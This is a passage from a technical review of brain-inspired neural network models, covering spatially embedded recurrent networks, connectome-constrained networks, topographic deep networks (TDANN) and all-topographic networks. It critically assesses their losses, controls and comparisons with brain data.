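In this model, distance is penalised but also useful, because the delay between two units equals the distance between them. Suppose a word contains two sounds 30 milliseconds apart. If the signal for the earlier sound travels for 30 milliseconds longer, both signals reach a unit together, and the unit can detect the sequence. If distance were only penalised, training could move all the units to the same point. Every connection would then have zero length, and the penalty would no longer favour one pattern of connections over another.

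To move a unit, the algorithm calculates how slightly changing each of the unit's delays would affect the loss, then combines these effects into a direction. A layer of 128 units has more than 16,000 delays, but the units' positions in two dimensions require only 256 coordinates. On the spoken digits, networks with learned positions were about as accurate as networks that learned each delay separately.

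Mészáros and colleagues then compared networks with separately learned delays, networks with learned positions, and networks with learned positions and a distance cost. All had a penalty on weights but no communicability term. Modularity rose steadily with penalty strength only in the networks with the distance cost. In the other two groups it peaked at a weaker penalty. Clustering was higher without the distance cost. So a distance cost can produce modules without a communicability term, but these results don't support the idea that it also raises clustering, one of the two components of small-worldness.

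At the strongest penalty, the networks without a distance cost could lose all their recurrent connections without losing accuracy, so their modularity at that setting is a property of connections the task doesn't need. The experiment also applied the penalty only to the weights, not the positions, so the units were under no pressure to collapse to a point. It remains uncertain whether useful delays would be enough to keep them apart under that pressure.

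Training also produced a simple map of sound frequency. Inputs for similar frequencies connected most strongly to units near each other, although the loss contained no term for this.

### From a grid to measured cortex

*Connectome-constrained spatially embedded recurrent neural networks* (Rovný, Akarca and colleagues, 2024), from the Cambridge group, was an early attempt to use real anatomy. Each network had 246 units, each placed at the position of a different region of the human brain. Training penalised distance and included a term that compared the network's communicability values with those of one person's connectome, a map of the brain's fibre connections. This term matched only the overall distribution of values and didn't specify which regions should communicate well. The networks learned the original task with 100 per cent accuracy.

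*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) used measurements of individual neurons from MICrONS, a project that recorded neural activity in a mouse's visual cortex and reconstructed the wiring of the same tissue with an electron microscope. Each of the 312 units corresponded to one neuron. The study tested eleven combinations of measured or artificial positions, starting weights and communicability terms, with 20 networks per combination.

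The networks learned three tasks: the original one, judging the dominant direction in noisy motion, and responding or holding back after a delay. The table shows mean accuracy for five of the combinations. All five include a penalty on weight, and all except the first multiply that penalty by distance and communicability.

| Starting weights | Positions | Original task | Motion | Respond or hold back |
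|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 62.5% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Standard | Grid | 62.4% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Standard | Measured | 62.8% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| From recorded activity | Measured | 91.7% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
| From activity, permuted | Measured | 95.0% | 86.6% | 95.1% |

Starting weights based on correlations in the recorded activity made the largest difference. Permuting these weights did not lower performance, so their benefit did not depend on which neuron had which weights. Shakiba and colleagues attribute the benefit to the statistical structure of the weights. However, they also report that drawing new weights from the same distribution lowered performance. This is hard to reconcile with the permutation result if the permutation shuffled individual weights at random.

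The sign and scale of the activity-based starting weights may explain the result. These weights were all positive and scaled so that activity in the recurrent layer would fade slowly, which suits tasks with a delay, whereas the standard starting weights were a mix of positive and negative values. When the researchers allowed only positive recurrent weights, networks with the standard start fell to chance level, while those with the activity-based start remained accurate. A control with random positive weights, scaled in the same way, would help show how much the recorded activity itself contributed.

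The baselines' poor results are a larger problem. Their accuracy on the original task was 62.4 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent a network can reach without remembering the goal, whereas about four in ten of the original seRNNs exceeded 90 per cent. Shakiba and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.3 for every combination, above the strongest value that Aslan and Nitschke tried. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the penalty may have been too strong for networks with standard starting weights. The study therefore supports the claim that good starting weights help under a heavy penalty more than the claim that ordinary seRNNs learn poorly.

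The apparent benefit of real positions has a similar weakness. The researchers scaled the measured coordinates to run from 0 to 1 along each axis. If they did not scale the grid in the same way, its distances were larger and its networks had a heavier penalty.

Networks with measured positions and communicability in the product reached a modularity $Q$ of about 0.4 to 0.5. A version that penalised distance and separately matched the distribution of communicability, as Rovný and colleagues had done, was just as accurate but much less modular. So high accuracy did not require modules, and the distance penalty did not guarantee them. Since Mészáros and colleagues obtained modules from distance without communicability, how much each factor raises modularity probably depends on the task and the rest of the training.

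### Brain distances and brain activity

Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, compared trained networks with recordings of human brain activity. In this preprint from August 2026, each network had 100 units, one for each of 100 regions in the left half of the cortex. There were 100 networks of each of three kinds:

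- Unconstrained networks received input and produced output through all their units.
- Masked networks received input only through 14 units representing visual regions, and produced output only through 27 units representing association regions, which are further from the senses.
- Networks called bioRNNs had the same restrictions and an extra term in the loss based on the distances between the brain regions.

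The extra term is $\lambda(1 - r)$, where $\lambda$ sets its strength and $r$ is the correlation between the recurrent weights and the nearness of the regions they connect. The term is lowest when weights are high between nearby regions and low between distant ones. It is not a wiring cost, because doubling every weight leaves $r$ unchanged. The weights also keep their signs, so a strong negative connection between distant regions can lower the loss. The study therefore tests the effect of brain geometry but not of reducing wiring.

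The networks saw a sample stimulus and then three test stimuli, separated by delays, and had to respond only to the one that matched the sample. Chance accuracy was 33 per cent. In the table, learning time is the number of training rounds before accuracy levelled off, and the last column gives the match with brain activity.

| Network | Accuracy | Learning time | Match with fMRI ($z$) |
|---|---|---|---|
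| Unconstrained | 92.0% | 4,019 | about 0 |
| Masked | 74.3% | 21,150 | about 0 |
| bioRNN | 75.9% | 11,729 | 5.54 |

Restricting the inputs and outputs by masking lowered accuracy by almost 18 points. Adding brain distances then raised it by less than 2 points, which is small compared with the variation among the networks, and reduced learning time by almost half. No group combined brain distances with unrestricted inputs and outputs, so it is unknown whether geometry helps or hurts an otherwise unconstrained network.

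The brain data came from 100 young adults who performed a different memory task during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity through changes in blood oxygen. For each network, Beyh and colleagues found the five patterns across units that captured most of its activity, and measured how much of the variation in the fMRI data these patterns accounted for. Any five patterns would account for some of it, so they compared the result with 1,000 random sets of patterns. The $z$ score is the number of standard deviations by which a network's result exceeds the random average.

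The unconstrained networks could hardly have scored above zero because, by the reordering argument, nothing ties their unit 17 to brain region 17. Even a network with perfectly brain-like activity would fail unless its units happened to be in the right order. The restrictions in the masked networks only separate the units into input, output and intermediate groups, and the units within each group remain interchangeable. The gap between 0 and 5.54 is therefore little evidence about whether the brain's particular geometry matters.

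Beyh and colleagues addressed this better with a control that rotated the map of brain regions on a sphere, giving each region the position of another. Regions that had been close together generally stayed close, but they were now in the wrong part of the cortex. The researchers trained five new networks for each of 200 rotated maps, and these 1,000 networks had an average $z$ of 3.42.

Spatial smoothness alone can explain why the shuffled maps worked at all. Neighbouring brain regions tend to have similar activity, so a network whose activity also varies smoothly across regions will capture some of the pattern. Since $z$ rises in proportion to the variation explained beyond chance, the shuffled networks achieved about three-fifths of the bioRNNs' advantage over random patterns. None of the 200 shuffled maps did as well as the real one, so the regions' true positions improved the match. The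 size of that improvement may depend on the task's route through the brain, because the rotation also changed the distances between the input and output regions.

A test with random noise led to a similar conclusion. Trained bioRNNs kept much of their match with fMRI when they were fed noise. The part of the match common to task and noise had a $z$ of 3.79, while the part specific to the task had a $z$ of 1.97. Most of the resemblance thus comes from the network's spatial layout, and less comes from the task.

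Early in training, the weights came to follow brain distances closely while accuracy stayed at zero. The match with fMRI then rose, mostly before accuracy did. As the networks learned the task, their weights moved partly away from the brain's geometry, and the strongest connections became longer on average. The weakening correlation between weight and length in Sheeran and colleagues' networks fits this pattern, although their penalty and task were different. Both sets of networks seem to have needed some connections that a purely local layout would not provide.

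The bioRNNs also developed hubs, or units with many connections, among the 59 units that handled neither input nor output. These hubs tended to connect to one another, and clustering rose. Masked networks showed some of the same features early in training but largely lost them later.

### Which findings have been repeated?

The table lists the main findings of the 2023 study and the later evidence for each.

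| Finding | Later evidence | Number of units |
|---|---|---|
| More modular than L1 controls | Sheeran and colleagues, on two tasks | 100 |
| | Mészáros and colleagues, with distance but no communicability | 128 |
| | Shakiba and colleagues, with measured positions, though their L1 controls did not learn the tasks | 312 |
| Small-world structure | Aslan and Nitschke, rising with penalty strength | 50 to 200 |
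| | Shakiba and colleagues, in networks with communicability in the product | 312 |
| A useful range of penalty strength | Aslan and Nitschke | 50 to 200 |
| Related functions close together | Mészáros and colleagues, for sound frequencies instead of a remembered goal | 128 |
| Mixed selectivity and lower activation energy | No direct test in these studies | – |

Modularity has the broadest support, but the original group ran the cleanest replication, which used the same penalty and included controls that learned the task. Mixed selectivity most needs an independent test because it was the least predictable of the 2023 findings.

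Most of the tasks are also still simple, and networks are usually trained on one at a time. *Cortically Embedded RNNs* (Sevenster, 2025) moves toward a broader test by training networks with cortical positions and restricted inputs on multiple tasks.

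## How does making neighbours respond alike produce the maps of visual cortex?

Most of the recurrent networks described so far had a penalty on their connections, but vision models more often use a smoothness loss on responses. The main example is the topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN), which is trained on a visual task together with a loss that is low when nearby units have correlated responses. After training, an early layer contains an orientation map with pinwheels, and a late layer contains patches for faces, places and other categories. This result is less impressive the more of that structure the loss already specifies.

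### The first face clusters

Lee and DiCarlo (2019) introduced the model in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography*, a short study that began as a conference paper in 2018. They modelled monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which contains face patches and is the last stage of the ventral stream, the series of brain areas that supports visual recognition.

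They started from AlexNet, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, and gave each unit in its first fully connected layer a random position on a flat sheet. They used the similarity of two neurons' responses as a stand-in for how close together the neurons should be, rather than penalising wiring directly. This works only if neurons that respond similarly are also the ones that exchange signals.

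A curve fitted to recordings from macaque IT cortex describes how the similarity between two neurons' responses falls with the distance between them. Ten networks, each with different starting weights, learned to sort 1.2 million images into 1,000 classes, with a penalty whenever the similarity between their units' responses departed from this curve. Units that responded more to faces than to other objects formed clusters, and the share of face units fell with distance from a cluster's centre about as it does in a macaque face patch.

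The fall-off is weak evidence, because the curve already specified how quickly similarity should decline with distance in IT cortex. But the curve contained no information about faces, so the existence of a face cluster is stronger evidence than the shape of its edges.

Lee, Margalit and colleagues (2020), in *Topographic deep artificial neural networks reproduce the hallmarks...*, applied the idea to several IT layers. They reported that face patches in different layers were connected, and that face responses depended less on viewing angle in higher layers. These features appeared after training on a range of naturalistic images but not on highly unnatural ones, so the spatial penalty alone could not have produced them.

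### Giving every unit a place

In *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*, Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024) extended the model to the whole ventral stream. They used ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, and placed the units of each of eight layers on a separate square sheet, sized according to estimates for the human brain. The V1 layer has 100,352 units on 13.5 square centimetres. The last layer represents ventral temporal cortex (VTC), the human counterpart of IT cortex, and has 25,088 units on 49 square centimetres.

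Weight sharing causes a problem here, because a change to one copy of a feature detector changes all the others. If a detector lies next to a detector for vertical edges in one place and next to one for colour in another, no single change can make it resemble all its neighbours. Margalit and colleagues therefore arranged the units before the main training, in five steps:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-18 on the task alone.
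2. Place each unit in the part of the sheet that corresponds to the part of the image it responds to.
3. Choose a small neighbourhood and swap two of its units at random. Undo the swap if it makes responses to striped patterns less similar among neighbours. Repeat this 500 times in each of 10,000 neighbourhoods.
4. Fix the positions permanently and replace all the weights with new random ones.
5. Train the network on the task loss and the spatial loss together.

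The striped patterns are justified by analogy with development. Waves of activity with edge-like fronts cross the retina and help organise the visual system without any visual experience.

Step 4 discards the weights, so the sorting cannot give the network a finished orientation map. It preserves only which detectors are neighbours. If copies of detector 12 lie next to copies of detector 40 over much of the sheet, making those two detectors alike lowers the loss in all those places. Copies of the same detector may also end up side by side, and these always share a preferred angle. Some smoothness could therefore come from the positions alone. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each place in the image its own weights.

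### The spatial loss

For every pair of units $i$ and $j$ in a neighbourhood, the loss uses two numbers. The first, $r_{ij}$, is the correlation between their responses over a batch of images. The second is their nearness,

$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_{ij} + 1}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them on the sheet. The spatial loss compares the two lists of numbers:

$$SL = 1 - \text{Corr}(r, D)$$

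It is 0 when response correlation rises in a straight line with nearness, 1 when the two are unrelated, and 2 when near pairs are consistently the least alike.

In this example, four units sit on a line, 1 mm apart. A responds much like B, and C much like D. The table gives the nearness of each pair when the units are arranged in two different orders.

| Pair | Response correlation $r$ | $D$ in order A, B, C, D | $D$ in order A, C, B, D |
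|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| C–D | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| B–C | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A–C | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B–D | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A–D | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the order A, B, C, D, the correlation between $r$ and $D$ is 0.86, so the loss is 0.14. In the order A, C, B, D, the correlation is −0.18 and the loss is 1.18. Because a TDANN cannot swap B and C, training in the second order has to make A respond more like C and less like B.

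Halving all six response correlations would leave the loss at 0.14, because only their pattern matters. Margalit and colleagues call this the relative loss. An earlier version, the absolute loss, averages the difference between $r$ and $D$ over all pairs, so it requires the two to match in size. On a smaller sheet, with the four units spaced 0.1 mm apart in the order A, B, C, D, the relative loss stays at 0.14 while the absolute loss rises from 0.15 to 0.41. To reach zero absolute loss, even the responses of A and D, the farthest pair, would need a correlation of 0.77. Margalit and colleagues found that the absolute loss required abnormally high correlations in layers where the distances were short.

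The relative loss also favours less similarity between units at opposite ends of a neighbourhood, so it is not purely local. In the VTC-like layer, a neighbourhood is 31 mm wide on a sheet 70 mm wide, so it covers about a fifth of the area. The loss therefore falls between the strictly local losses and the global ones that Truong and Hasson objected to.

The full training loss adds the spatial losses of the eight layers to the task loss:

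$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\, SL_k$$

The spatial weight $\alpha$ is 0.25 in every layer. A layer with the example's four units would add about 0.03 to the total in the order A, B, C, D and about 0.30 in the order A, C, B, D. For the task, Margalit and colleagues used SimCLR, a self-supervised method that needs no labels. It makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to represent them alike and to represent copies of different images differently.

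### Orientation maps in the early layer

The researchers showed the networks striped patterns at eight angles to find each unit's preferred angle. They compared the TDANN with four controls: task-only networks with no spatial loss, untrained networks with random weights and positions, and two self-organizing maps, one given hand-picked features and the other given features from a trained network. The ranges in the table cover networks with different random starts.

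| | Sharply tuned units | Map smoothness | Pinwheel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 45% | 0.68 | about 3.1 |
| TDANN | 20–31% | 0.64–0.83 | 2.0–2.3 |
| Task only | 35–50% | 0.28–0.39 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Untrained | 1–3% | 0.03–0.04 | 0 |
| Self-organizing map, hand-picked features | 0% | 0.92 | 3.7–4.5 |
| Self-organizing map, network features | 0% | 0.81–0.86 | 0 |

The TDANN is the only model that comes close to V1 on both tuning and smoothness. On tuning alone, the task-only networks match monkey V1 better. The spatial loss therefore improved the map but left fewer units with a sharp preference for one angle, perhaps because units that must resemble several neighbours cannot specialise as much. The task-only networks also have smoother maps than the untrained ones, which may be because positions were sorted before training.

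Pinwheels are more informative than smoothness because the loss has no term for them, and a smooth map need not have any. The self-organizing map with network features was smoother than macaque V1 but had no detectable pinwheels. The TDANN has them, but its pinwheel density is about a third below the macaque's. Density here is the number of pinwheels relative to the spacing between regions that prefer the same angle. The TDANN's map is also much coarser, with a spacing of about 3.5 mm, compared with 1 mm in macaque V1. Margalit and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to modelling a human brain instead of a macaque's, and report that adding units can overcome it.

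The same layer also contained a map of preferred stripe width. Its smoothness was 0.38 to 0.54, compared with 0.53 in the macaque and 0.23 to 0.36 in the task-only networks.

### Category patches in the late layer

The VTC-like layer was compared with fMRI scans of eight people. The people and the networks were given the same 1,440 images of faces, bodies, written characters, places and objects. A patch was a large continuous area of network units, or of points in the scan, that responded much more strongly to one category than to the others.

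The TDANN had a few patches for each category, as people do, and neither their number ($p = 0.99$) nor their area ($p = 0.67$) differed significantly from the human values. Task-only networks had no such clusters. Another topographic model, the interactive topographic network, had patches of about the right size but more than twice as many. The self-organizing map had about the right number of patches, but they were too large.

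A non-significant difference is weak evidence of a match when the comparison involves only eight people and a few networks. The number of patches counted also depends on the response threshold. Margalit and colleagues say they used the same thresholds for people and models, but their table of settings lists 4 for people, 2 for the TDANN, 8 for the interactive network and 10 for the self-organizing map. The method also discarded areas smaller than 100 square millimetres. Different settings could have changed each model's count.

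The arrangement of the patches matches human VTC less well. Margalit and colleagues scored how often selectivity for two categories occurred in the same places, from 0 (never together) through 0.5 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). For faces and bodies, the TDANN scored 0.63 to 0.71 and people 0.66 to 0.72. For faces and places, the TDANN scored 0.14 to 0.26 and people 0.40 to 0.45, so the model separates these two categories too strongly. The model also has object patches, which human VTC lacks, and a large place patch in the middle of the sheet with face patches on either side. In people, the face patches lie closer to the outer side of the brain than the place patches do.

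Margalit and colleagues also compared the networks with people on which categories produce similar response patterns, a measure that ignores where the units are. The TDANN's agreement with people was 0.69 to 0.73, slightly above the task-only networks' 0.65 to 0.68. Most of this agreement comes from learning the task, while the spatial loss determines whether the units that respond to a category lie together.

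### What the loss dictates and what it leaves free

Truong and Hasson's circularity objection to global losses also applies to the TDANN's smoothness scores, because its designers trained it to produce smooth maps. A high score shows that training worked, and a close match with the brain shows that the designers chose a suitable spatial weight.

Features that the loss does not determine, such as the number and placement of patches, are better evidence, but only if they change when something other than the smoothness loss changes. Margalit and colleagues tested this by replacing the task or the form of the loss while keeping $\alpha$ at 0.25.

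| Training | Early map smoothness | Pinwheel density | Face map smoothness | Mean number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, relative loss (TDANN) | 0.71 | 2.14 | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| Supervised with category labels, relative loss | 0.56 | 2.07 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Self-supervised, absolute loss | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Changing the task while keeping the same spatial loss removed the patches but hardly affected the pinwheels. Networks trained on either of two large sets of natural photographs developed both kinds of map, while networks trained on noise or simple artificial images developed only the V1-like organisation. The patches therefore depend on what the network learns, not on the spatial loss alone.

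This is good evidence against the strongest form of the objection, but it does not show that patches require self-supervised learning. Lee and DiCarlo found face clusters in networks trained with category labels, though with a different architecture and spatial loss. A supervised ResNet-18 might also form patches if the spatial weight were larger, because the effect of $\alpha$ can depend on the task.

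The choice of the weight $\alpha$ also limits the evidence. With $\alpha$ at zero there were no organised maps, and at high values the maps deteriorated. Most measures were closest to the brain at 0.25, although the smoothness of the orientation map was closest at 0.1 and the share of sharply tuned units at lower values. Margalit and colleagues used these comparisons to select 0.25, so agreement on any one of them is partly the result of fitting. The fact that one setting works for so many measures in two different areas is more notable.

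The size of the patches may also depend partly on the designers' choices. They took the area of each sheet from anatomy and estimated the width of each neighbourhood from the reach of sideways connections in the macaque brain. The loss compares near and far pairs only within a neighbourhood, so the neighbourhood's width may influence how large a patch can grow. Training networks with wider and narrower neighbourhoods would show whether patch size changes with neighbourhood width.

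The loss specifies placement less than any other feature, and the TDANN gets placement only partly right. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* found a similar limit when it used other images to compare five TDANNs with two parts of visual cortex. The networks reproduced the division between animate and inanimate things in the ventral part, but not the map in the lateral part, which is organised by how strongly objects are associated with action. This failure does not refute the TDANN, which was designed as a model of the ventral stream. But Margalit and colleagues suggest that self-supervised learning with a smoothness constraint might also explain maps for hearing, touch and other functions, and the lateral result is a reason to doubt that the explanation is so general.

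### Dimensionality and wiring between layers

Making units alike reduces the number of independent ways in which a layer's activity can vary. Margalit and colleagues measured this with effective dimensionality,

$$ED = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along one independent pattern of activity. Four patterns with equal variation give an $ED$ of 4. If one pattern accounts for 70 per cent of the variation and three others for 10 per cent each, the $ED$ is only 1.9.

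Human VTC had an average $ED$ of 16.7. Without a spatial loss, the VTC-like layer had an $ED$ of 27.8 after self-supervised training and 76.8 after supervised training. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, these values fell to 13.2 and 42.7, and the absolute loss lowered the self-supervised value to 6.5. A spatial loss almost inevitably lowers $ED$ but does not specify by how much, so the TDANN's closeness to the human value is mildly informative. However, the human value comes from fMRI, which averages over many neurons in each measurement, so the dimensionality of the neurons themselves could differ.

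Whether the spatial loss makes responses more brain-like depends on the method of comparison. Weighted mixtures of many TDANN units predicted each neuron's activity no better than mixtures from a network without topography. When the researchers paired each unit with a single point in a person's fMRI scan, the TDANN matched clearly better, with the best match at $\alpha = 0.25$. One-to-one pairing is a stricter test, because a mixture can fit a neuron that no single unit resembles. It may also favour smooth models, because a unit that responds like its neighbours resembles a local average, as does a point in an fMRI scan.

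The wiring result needs more caution. A TDANN has no connections within a layer, and its training does not shorten the connections between layers. Margalit and colleagues instead estimated how much fibre would be needed to link the active parts of two successive layers:

1. Show the network a photograph and find the most active units in each layer (the top 1 per cent in the VTC-like layers).
2. Add imaginary fibres from the first layer until the active units are, on average, close enough to the start of one (within 10 mm in these layers).
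3. Place the same number of fibre ends among the active units of the next layer, match starts to ends economically, and add up the lengths.

Estimated fibre length and accuracy on object categories both fell as $\alpha$ increased. Median accuracy was 43.9 per cent at $\alpha = 0.25$, compared with 48.5 per cent without the spatial loss.

The fibres are shorter largely because neighbouring units respond alike. If active units lie in a few clusters, a few fibres can serve them, whereas scattered units need more. The estimate also ignores the network's actual weights, so two networks with the same activity but different connections would get the same score. It supports the idea that clustered responses would let a brain use less long-distance wiring, but it does not show that saving wiring caused the clusters, or that the model's layout has the shortest possible wiring.

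### Predicting the effects of brain stimulation

If neighbouring units in a model have similar functions, disturbing a small area should affect some abilities more than others. *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects of Direct IT Cortical Interventions* (Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues, 2024) used this prediction to test TDANNs against experiments on monkeys. The experimenters had activated small areas of IT cortex with an electric current, or silenced them with light or the drug muscimol, and measured how the animals' judgements of images changed.

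For each method, the researchers built a module that converts a dose of current, light or drug into changes in activity at different distances from its source. They set the modules' parameters using only neural recordings, not the behavioural results. They then turned four earlier studies into five tests, which covered judging the gender of faces, recognising objects, telling faces from other things and identifying faces. The TDANN, trained here on category labels, reproduced the main qualitative result in all five tests, while a model with randomly placed units did so in only one.

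The random layout's failure is unsurprising, because a local injection there affects an arbitrary mixture of units and slightly disturbs many abilities, even if the network performs well when intact. The comparison is therefore good evidence that clustering matters for predicting such experiments. But a different model with clusters of roughly the right sizes might also pass, since passing each test required only that an effect go in the right direction.

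*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) used TDANNs to choose where to stimulate IT cortex. Two macaques with electrode grids in IT viewed an image and then chose between two alternatives. The researchers first recorded responses at the electrodes to 4,000 computer-generated images. To give each electrode a counterpart in the model, they tried a simulated grid at many positions and angles on the model's sheet and kept the placement where the model's responses best matched the recordings.

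For each candidate electrode, an image generator produced a series of seven images designed to drive that site more and more strongly. The two ends of the series became the alternatives. The model simulated stimulation with the formula

$$\Delta r(d) = \min(r_{\text{base}} + \gamma f,\ r_{\text{max}})\; e^{-d/\lambda}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the change in activity at distance $d$, $r_{\text{base}}$ is a resting rate of 30 impulses per second, $r_{\text{max}}$ is a cap of 200 impulses per second, $f$ is the frequency of the electric pulses, and $\gamma$ converts that frequency into extra activity. The effect falls to 37 per cent of its full size at a distance of $\lambda$, which grows with the current, and to 14 per cent at twice that distance. The researchers then tested the monkeys with the combinations of electrode and images for which the model predicted the largest shift in choices.

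| Experiment | Monkeys | Correlation between predicted and observed shifts | Average shift in the intended direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.58 and 0.53 | Not significant |
| 2 | 1 | 0.09 | Significant ($p = 0.043$) |

In the first experiment, the model helped to predict which combinations of electrodes would have larger effects, but stimulation did not reliably move choices in the intended direction. In the second, which allowed candidate electrodes to be closer together, stimulation did move choices as intended, but the model no longer predicted the differences between combinations. The reported correlation of 0.09 and its $p$-value of 0.8 suggest that this analysis had only about ten data points, too few to distinguish that correlation from one of 0.5. The model also overestimated how far choices would shift. The second monkey could not take part because the signal from its implant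 had deteriorated.

Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare the chosen combinations with randomly selected ones. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the shift in the second experiment depended on the model's recommendations, since the images for each electrode were already chosen using that electrode's recorded responses.

It is also unclear how much topographic training contributed. In the conference version, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) report that an otherwise identical ResNet-18 trained without the spatial loss predicted the recordings from one monkey about as well. A model of stimulation needs a layout because the current spreads through space, but by the reordering argument, researchers could arrange an ordinary network's units after training, using the recordings as a guide. If that network worked equally well for choosing electrodes,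 training with a spatial loss would be unnecessary.

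## What changes when each place in the image learns its own weights?

The TDANN gives every unit a position but still shares weights across the image. Lu and colleagues removed this restriction in the all-topographic neural network (All-TNN), where each unit learns its own weights and a smoothness loss makes neighbouring units alike. The change lowers accuracy but lets the map differ from one part of the image to another, which a convolutional network can't do however its units are arranged.

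### Why weight sharing prevents a true map

Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, write the difference for a one-dimensional image. A convolutional layer computes

$$z_i = \sum_j w_{i-j}\,x_j$$

and a locally connected layer computes

$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the input at place $j$ and $z_i$ is the output at place $i$. In both layers, the weights are zero unless $i$ and $j$ are close together. The convolutional weight depends only on the offset $i-j$, so the detector at place 10 is identical to the one at place 50. The locally connected layer has a separate weight for each pair of places. A detector that spans 3 inputs and appears at 100 places has 3 weights in the first layer and 300 in the second.

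Real layers have many detectors at each place in the image. Suppose there are 64, arranged in an 8 by 8 square, and the squares lie side by side in the order of the image to form a sheet. In a convolutional network, all the squares are identical. A researcher could arrange the detectors so that the preferred angle changes smoothly within a square, but the same arrangement would repeat across the sheet, and no part of the sheet could have more varied detectors than another. Weight sharing is also biologically implausible, because a neuron has no way to copy a change in its connections to other neurons across the cortex.

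### How an All-TNN works

An All-TNN has six layers, each on its own sheet, followed by an output layer that assigns the image to one of 565 categories. Each unit takes input from a small area of the layer below, its receptive field. The units form squares like those in the example, and all the units in a square have the same receptive field. Adjacent squares cover adjacent parts of the image. The weights start out random, and each unit learns its own.

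The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i,j} \frac{D(w_{i,j},\,w_{i+1,j}) + D(w_{i,j},\,w_{i,j+1})}{2}$$

where $w_{i,j}$ is the list of weights of the unit in row $i$ and column $j$, $N_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the smoothness loss. $D$ is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of weights. The weights (1, 0) and (2, 0) have a distance of 0, because they differ only in size. The distance between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.29, and between (1, 0) and (0, 1) it is 1.

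The formula compares each unit with the neighbour below it and the neighbour to its right. Opposite edges of the sheet count as adjacent, so the loss treats every place the same way and has no built-in centre.

Lu and colleagues compared weights because units with similar weights also have correlated responses, while units with correlated responses may detect different features that happen to occur together. *Weight-similarity Topographic Networks Improve Retinotopy and Noise Robustness* supports this choice with a test on small image tasks, in which a loss on weights produced higher correlations between neighbouring units' responses than a loss on the correlations themselves.

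A smoothness loss and weight sharing make different units similar, so the loss isn't a milder form of weight sharing. Convolution gives units at the same position in every square the same weights, and lets units within a square differ. The smoothness loss mostly makes neighbours within a square similar. A perfectly smooth sheet would repeat one detector everywhere, whereas the convolutional layer in the example has 64 different ones.

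### Where the accuracy goes

Lu and colleagues trained All-TNNs with $\alpha$ at 1, 10 and 100, and compared them with a convolutional network and a locally connected network, which is an All-TNN with $\alpha$ at zero. Both controls had the same number of units and the same receptive fields as the All-TNNs. They trained five networks of each kind to classify ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories chosen for their importance to people.

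The convolutional networks classified 43.2 per cent of new images correctly, the locally connected networks 36.9 per cent, and the All-TNNs 34.5, 36.0 and 35.8 per cent as $\alpha$ increased. Most of the gap between the All-TNNs and the convolutional networks comes from giving up weight sharing, which lowers accuracy by 6.3 points before any smoothness loss is added. This is almost nine-tenths of the 7.2-point gap at $\alpha = 10$, and over seven-tenths of the gap at $\alpha = 1$, where it is widest. Strengthening the smoothness loss did not steadily lower accuracy, since the All-TNNs with the weakest smoothness loss were the least accurate.

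A theoretical result helps to explain why networks with separate weights need more training images. In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified problem in which an image has $k$ patches of $d$ pixels each. One randomly chosen patch contains a faint pattern, the others contain only noise, and the network must tell whether the pattern is positive or negative. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a convolutional network needs about $k + d$ training images, while a locally connected one needs at least $kd$. With 100 patches of 25 pixels, that is 125 versus 2,500. The convolutional network's shared detector learns from every image, while each detector in the locally connected network learns only from the images where the pattern falls in its patch.

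Separate weights also lower accuracy in larger networks. Pogodin and colleagues trained a small ResNet-18 on ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes) and obtained 63.5 per cent accuracy with convolution and 46.7 per cent with separate weights. Then, at intervals during training, they set the weights of corresponding units at different places to their average. This raised accuracy to 61.7 per cent when done after every batch of 256 images, and to 54.5 per cent when done after every hundredth batch. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large. The same treatment would probably improve an All-TNN's accuracy too, but it would make the different parts of its map alike again.

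More varied training images may recover some of the loss without any copying. When Lu and colleagues trained All-TNNs with the self-supervised method SimCLR and then added a classifier, accuracy rose to 41.0 per cent. SimCLR crops the images heavily, which moves objects around, so more of them appear at each place. But they did not train a convolutional network in the same way, so this figure does not show that the gap has narrowed.

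The weights can also differ from place to place but stay related. The master's thesis *Deep Neural Networks with Biologically Inspired Local Connectivity and Topographic Organization* (Rechtorík, 2026) used a second network to generate each unit's weights from descriptions of the units and the offsets between them. The best version trained without a similarity loss was about as accurate as convolutional networks that needed the same amount of computation. A different version produced the smoothest orientation maps, so it is not clear that one network can have both advantages.

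### Maps that follow the content of the images

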